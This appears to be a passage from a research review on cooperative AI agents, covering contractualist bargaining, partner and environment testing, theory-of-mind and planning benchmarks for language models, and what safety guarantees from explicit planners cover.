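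Models that simulated a negotiation were right nearly every time but wrote the most text, while models that followed rules wrote little and did badly on the hard stories. Models prompted to choose a method based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake fell in between on both accuracy and length.

This shows that a prompt can steer how much effort a model uses, but it is weak evidence that the resulting decisions are good. The researchers wrote the correct answers using mutual benefit as the standard, and the negotiation prompt told the models to maximise mutual benefit. In every hard story, the correct answer was to break the rule. A real assistant could too easily conclude that an absent person would agree to whatever its user wants. For access to private files, a designer might reasonably keep the rule even when a simulated owner agrees.

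### Unequal bargainers and missing parties

An agreement can benefit everyone and still be unfair. Suppose an employer and a worker can produce 10 an hour together and must divide it. If neither has an alternative, the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, gives them 5 each. If the employer could make 6 with somebody else and the worker has no other offer, that product is w × (10 − w − 6), where w is the worker's share. It is largest when the worker gets 2 and the employer gets 8. An agent that simulated such negotiations faithfully would offer the worst terms to the people with the fewest options.

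Levine and colleagues concede that many people find such bargains wrong and that their theory of moral psychology doesn't directly explain why. They add that many people are also drawn to the opposite view, that any arrangement is acceptable if both sides agree to it. A theory that describes human psychology can leave this conflict unresolved, but an AI agent has to act, so its designer must decide whether to limit the influence of bargaining power, for instance by setting a minimum that no simulated bargain may go below.

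Another option is to compare people's reasons. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) describes a way for home robots to do this, based on the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's test of whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. The robot builds arguments for and against an action from each person's point of view, then checks whether one person's reason outweighs another's, regardless of how many people are on each side. An exploited worker's objection could therefore succeed even if the worker had no other job to go to. But somebody still has to decide how strong each reason is. The paper illustrates the method with a worked example rather than an experiment.

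Every version also needs a list of the people whose agreement matters. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the theory can't easily explain people's moral judgements about animals or people not yet born. Neither can negotiate or offer anything in return. An agent helping a village divide its fishing rights could find a deal that suits every living villager but leaves no fish for their grandchildren. A designer can add a simulated representative for the grandchildren, but agreement among the villagers can't settle whether to do so or how much that representative's gains should count. Levine, Chater and colleagues respond to Lloyd and other critics in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* by revising the theory and clarifying its limits.

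The original theory also deals mainly with individuals and small groups, and barely covers relations between groups or large institutions. In those settings, modeling everyone individually is least practical, and an agent would most need a way to judge whether a rule is fair with little computation.

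## Testing the agent and comparing it with language-model agents

The engineer who wrote an agent's models will have trouble noticing what those models leave out. Testing the agent with partners less and less like the one it expects can reveal these omissions. A sensible order is to test it with copies of itself, then unfamiliar simulated partners, then partners who change strategy, and finally people.

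### Four rounds of partners

If two copies of the agent can't finish the task together, the world model, the planner or the code probably has a fault worth finding before anyone recruits participants. If they succeed, the agent can do its share of the work. But success is little evidence that it will work well with other partners, because each copy has an unusually accurate model of the other. A harder test pairs copies trained separately from different random starts, which exposes habits that work only with an identical partner. If the agent uses an explicit human model, the engineer can also give one copy a different β or let it look fewer steps ahead.

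An agent's performance depends on its environment as well as its partner. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* describes a game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals on a grid. Every agent did well with a familiar partner and familiar goal positions. Agents that had always trained with the same positions failed when the goals moved. An agent that had trained with itself over many positions coped with the move but did worse with an unfamiliar partner. When both the partner and the goal positions changed, it scored about half as much as an agent that had trained with varied partners and positions. An engineer should therefore test changes to the partner and the environment separately, then together.

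The second round uses simulated partners that were not used to build the agent. Some should imitate recorded people, and others should violate the human model's assumptions, such as by looking for forks in the wrong drawer. *CollabBench* (2026) uses a language model to play teammates with different profiles. Passing this round shows that the agent can handle the kinds of variety the engineer thought of, but real people may differ in other ways.

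In the third round, the partner changes strategy halfway through. The engineer chooses the moment, so the agent's response time is easy to measure. A pass shows that the agent keeps revising its belief, but not how it would cope with a partner who changes gradually or because of something the agent did.

Tests with people come last because people are the most expensive partners and the hardest to replace. The study with the grid game also had 73 people each play Overcooked with six agents, in random order and for 200 steps at a time. The agent that had trained with varied partners and kitchens scored highest, although it had never trained in the two kitchens used. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. It had learned to predict the next state of the kitchen, which depends partly on what the partner does, without anyone writing a partner model for it.

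Success with people is the best of the four kinds of evidence, but it covers only people like the participants, in short games with a goal the researchers set. People also adapt to the agent, so a pair may do well because the person has learned to work around the agent's faults.

### What to measure

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, argue that the team's score can hide this. In many Overcooked kitchens one player can do everything, so a person can make up for an agent that stands idle or ignores her. These invented numbers show how a score can mislead:

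| Invented example | Person alone | With assistant A | With assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soups served | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Actions the person took | 200 | 260 | 120 |
| Steps the assistant took to adjust to a new recipe | – | 40 | 8 |

Assistant A has the higher team score. But it cooks on its own and blocks the stove, so the person takes 60 more actions than she would alone. Assistant B saves her 80 actions. A is better for her only if one extra soup is worth 140 actions.

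An engineer should therefore report human effort saved as well as joint reward. The fairest comparison measures effort for a fixed amount of work, as Laidlaw and colleagues did when they counted the actions a builder needed to finish 90 per cent of a house. But less effort is not always better. In an Overcooked study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people delivered a growing share of the dishes over repeated games, while the team's score stayed the same. They seemed to prefer delivering, so an assistant that took over that job would have reduced their effort by taking away work they were happy to do.

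Biswas and colleagues measure cooperation by counting interdependent actions. Two actions are interdependent if one player's action makes the other's possible, as when one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The pair counts only if the onion ends up in a finished soup and the cooks don't just pass it back and forth. By this measure, leading agents cooperated little with people, even in teams with high scores, and often failed to respond when a partner tried to cooperate. But a low count isn't always a fault, because the best plan may be for each cook to work alone. The measure is most useful alongside the score, because it shows how the team achieved that score.

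Calibration of the agent's goal beliefs needs a separate test. The engineer compares the probabilities the agent gave its favourite goals with how often those goals turned out to be right. An agent that always gives two equally common goals 50 per cent each would pass this test without having learned anything. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the goal was right, 0 if not), also rewards useful beliefs. Lower scores are better:

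Says 80%, right 80% of the time: 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

Says 99%, right 80% of the time: 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.99² = 0.196

Says 50% every time: 0.25

Recovery time is the time between a partner's first action that contradicts the agent's belief and the agent's first action that fits the new situation. Goel and colleagues used a similar measure for their interruption rule. The engineer should also report how often the agent never recovers, because an average over successful recoveries leaves out the worst cases.

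The computing resources an agent uses include the time and energy for each decision and for any training. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports the number of calls to a language model and the decision time alongside the team's reward. If an agent uses an explicit model, a fair comparison would also include the hours an expert spent writing it.

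### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Many tests of theory of mind give a language model a story and ask what a character believes. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that such tests measure literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others, when they should measure functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. People who can predict a partner usually act on the prediction, but a language model may not.

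Riemer and colleagues measured adaptation by regret, which is the reward the best response to the partner would have earned minus the reward the model earned. In one experiment, language models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so a player choosing at random has an average regret of 1 per round.

| Player | Partner's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
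|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 correctly predicted that its partner would play rock but still chose its own move almost at random. Llama 3 70B had an average regret of 0.24 even when the prompt gave the partner's next move. The DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason before answering, adapted well but predicted badly. Its results were much less consistent with partners that copied its previous moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, its regret was 4.79 per round, compared with 0.25 for the simple program, but it beat the program in a coordination game.

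One reply is that playing at random is correct, because choosing each move a third of the time is the equilibrium strategy in rock, paper, scissors, and no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues accept that this makes sense against a perfect opponent, but people and most AI agents are not perfect, and an assistant that ignores their habits gives up much of the benefit of working with them. Another reply is that some systems only advise a person and never act. Riemer and colleagues grant this, but note that advice is usually more useful if it includes a recommended action.

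Other critics argue that a little extra training would fix the problem, and in these games it probably would, since a simple program learned them from scratch. But most companies don't retrain a model for each user, so the model has to adapt during the conversation. The critics are more convincing when they say the word "broken" is too strong. Prediction tests are incomplete for language models, but they are informative about an agent whose planner always acts on its beliefs.

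That is an argument for explicit models, although Riemer and colleagues don't make it. They point out that an agent can adapt perfectly without an explicit model of its partner. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) likewise defines functional theory of mind by behaviour alone. It uses four games to test separate parts of the ability, such as judging how confidently a partner can identify a target from a clue. The distinction now also appears in textbooks, including *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

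### Whether language models can plan

In the grant proposal, Zhi-Xuan criticizes language models' planning and theory of mind, partly on the basis of studies of older models. On planning, the proposal cites a 2024 paper by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues whose title begins "LLMs can't plan". On theory of mind, it cites Kim and colleagues' work on thought tracing, which mostly tested models from 2024.

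The claim about planning was accurate at the time but is now out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 new problems in PDDL, from eight domains used in an international planning competition. The block-stacking problems had up to 477 blocks. A validator checked every plan. The researchers also replaced all the names in the files with random strings, so a model couldn't rely on knowing what a truck or a block usually does.

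| Planner | Problems solved | Solved with names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu, a competition-winning planner, but the results varied widely between domains. Gemini solved 44 of 45 sandwich-making problems to the planner's 23, but only 16 of 45 planetary rover problems to the planner's 31. Gemini recognised some of the classic puzzles despite the random names, so familiarity may have helped it on those. In the four domains it did not recognise, it solved only seven fewer problems when the names were changed.

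Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters, but not the leading models, on eight kinds of planning question. Larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, were better at working out which actions are possible and what each one changes. They were hardly better at working out whether a goal can still be reached, or which facts must hold at some point in every successful plan. Giving the models files for recording their search did not generally help. Because small models still have this weakness, an assistant running on one in someone's home might fail to notice that the person has used up the only key.

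A cooperative agent also needs its planner to find short plans. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long, and they note that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible. Inverse planning compares the effort needed to reach different goals, so if a language model finds a needlessly long route to one of them, the assistant will misjudge how well the person's steps fit that goal.

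### Newer models and other minds

Tests of newer models no longer give a simple answer about whether they have theory of mind. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play hide-and-seek with two hiding places against programs that learn from the model's past choices. The seeker wins by choosing the same place as the hider. Because the researchers wrote the programs, they knew each program's exact belief at every moment and could check separately whether a model won, whether it predicted the program's next move and whether it had worked out the program's belief.

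On a small set of 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 chose the best action 67 per cent of the time. When the researchers told it the opponent's true belief, that rose to 96 per cent, whereas Llama 3 had struggled to use the correct belief even when it had it. GPT-5.4 had trouble inferring the belief from the history of the game. Its estimates had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for always answering 50 per cent.

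*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks closer to household work. Agents in a simulated home each know something the others don't, and they can send only a few messages. The researchers first checked that agents could complete each task when everyone knew everything, so failures should come mainly from trouble handling private information. On the hard tasks, none of the seven models, including GPT-5.4 and a Gemini Pro model, completed any task in all three attempts. They still correctly answered an average of 45 per cent of the questions about what other agents knew. In one failure, an agent named the right cabinet only after its partners had put the object in the wrong one.

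The zero is weaker evidence against language-model agents than it looks, because Juneja and colleagues created the hard tasks mostly from examples that GPT-5.4 and two other models had already failed. On the standard tasks, a Gemini Flash model succeeded in 42.5 per cent of attempts but correctly answered only 27.5 per cent of the belief questions, so it acted better than its answers suggest. The researchers also didn't give the agents a planner or test an agent with an explicit model of its partners.

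Language models adapt when a partner's behaviour is easy to recognise. In a repeated game described in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 had an average cooperation score of 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with partners who tried to exploit them. A player that copied its partner would also have adapted, so the result doesn't show that the models inferred their partners' intentions.

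All these models now have successors. As of December 2026, there appear to be no published results for the latest models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI on the planning problems, the hide-and-seek game or the household tasks. Planning improved so much between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 that a failure by GPT-5.4 is weak evidence that the latest models would also fail.

### What explicit models still add

Even if language models plan well, adding an explicit model could improve results, lower costs or make the agent easier to check.

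The cleanest evidence on performance compares the same language model with and without some form of partner model. Sivakumaran and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B in negotiations where at least five of six parties had to accept a deal:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62% |
| Told to think about the other parties | 68% |
| Trained to write a summary of a partner's reasoning | 64% |
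| Trained to represent that reasoning as vectors of numbers | 71% |

Modelling the partner helped, but the version whose partner model nobody can read directly did best. In Overcooked with GPT-5.4 as the partner, that version also scored 17.3 points higher than the unchanged model. There were only 100 negotiations per version, so the smaller differences in the table could be chance.

Xie and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 9 points higher as a hider over 50 rounds when it was asked for the opponent's strategy and likely next move before each choice. Its score as a seeker rose by 1.7, which could be chance. The jump from 67 to 96 per cent suggests that an accurate model of the opponent could add much more, but in that test the simulator supplied the belief. A real assistant would have to infer it, perhaps using the wrong model of the human.

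Fewer comparisons have tested the agents with people. No published experiment appears to have had people work on the same task with both an explicit-model assistant, such as CLIPS or AssistanceZero, and a leading language model from 2026, so we don't yet know which helps people more. The closest is Mangalindan and colleagues' robot experiment, which had only five participants.

The evidence that planners need fewer resources than language models is stronger for computing than for data. Scorpion Maidu ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and typically solved a problem within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, the open model in the comparison, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy. This difference in computing matters more in inverse planning than in ordinary planning. With 20 possible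 goals and ten guesses for each, an assistant may have to keep 200 plans up to date while a person walks across a kitchen.

Learning from less data is mainly an advantage over model-free learning, since the language models in *NormGym* also learned norms from little experience. The advantage matters most when each example takes up a person's time. Where a fast simulator exists, model-free learning can be practical even though it needs a lot of data. The agent that did best with the 73 people trained at about 30,000 steps per second on one graphics processor, so a billion steps would take about nine hours.

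The clearest difference between explicit models and language models is that explicit models are easier to check, because the belief an engineer reads in the log is the one the planner used. Riemer and colleagues note that a language model can give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its decision. Xie and colleagues similarly note that in their own experiment, a prediction written before a choice did not necessarily cause that choice.

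Researchers can recover some of this information from trained networks. In the Overcooked study, for example, they could read estimates of a partner's skill from the agent's internal state. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree*, a language model instead writes a decision tree that an engineer can read. But these studies did not measure whether engineers find faults faster with an explicit model, so that part of the case is still supported only by argument.

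### What a safety guarantee covers

Some proponents hope for more than easier checking, and Zhi-Xuan's proposal describes a web agent that would be "reliable-by-design". Zhi-Xuan also presented the approach in *Engineering Rational Cooperative AI via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (2026), a talk in the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, a series on AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees.

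Explicit models support some guarantees. A sound planner returns only plans that work, a complete planner finds a plan whenever one exists, and an optimal planner returns the best plan according to its objective. Bayes' rule gives the correct belief for a given prior and human model. If an assistant has calibrated beliefs and acts only when it is at least 95 per cent sure of the goal, it will be wrong about the goal in at most 5 per cent of the cases where it acts. The guarantees about plans apply only within the world model, and the 5 per cent limit requires a human model accurate enough to keep the beliefs calibrated.

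To say anything about a real kitchen, the engineer has to add the chance that each assumption is false. Suppose a person tells a robot that nothing with nuts may go on her plate, and the planner returns a plan that satisfies this rule. The plan can still fail if the robot misunderstood the rule, if a label in the world model is wrong, or if the robot's hand slips:

P(nuts on the plate) ≤ P(rule misunderstood) + P(label wrong) + P(hand slips)

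*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) gives a rough idea of the size of the first term. It tested six language models on translating video-game testers' informal requests into PDDL goals, and the best was right 96 per cent of the time. If the robot did as well, and the other two chances were 2 and 1 per cent, the bound would be 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 per cent. The planner adds nothing to the risk, but a 7 per cent chance of serving nuts to someone with an allergy is far too high.

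The sum is still useful, because it holds even if the failures are related, and it shows that the engineer should work on the translation first. But the engineer has to estimate each term by testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate is below 1 per cent, the engineer needs about 300 trials without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The estimate also applies only to situations like those in the trials.

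A language-model agent can have part of the same guarantee if an engineer checks its plans against a trusted world model. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a validator and discarded the ones that failed, so every plan they accepted was valid in the world model, whichever system had produced it.

Completeness is harder for a language-model agent to obtain. A complete planner that searches every possibility can prove that no sequence of permitted actions leads to a bad outcome, while a language model that finds no such sequence may have missed one. This guarantee is the more valuable one for safety, but it too depends on what the engineer wrote down. The kitchen file from earlier doesn't contain a stove, so a planner could use it to prove that the robot will never start a fire, even if the real kitchen has one.
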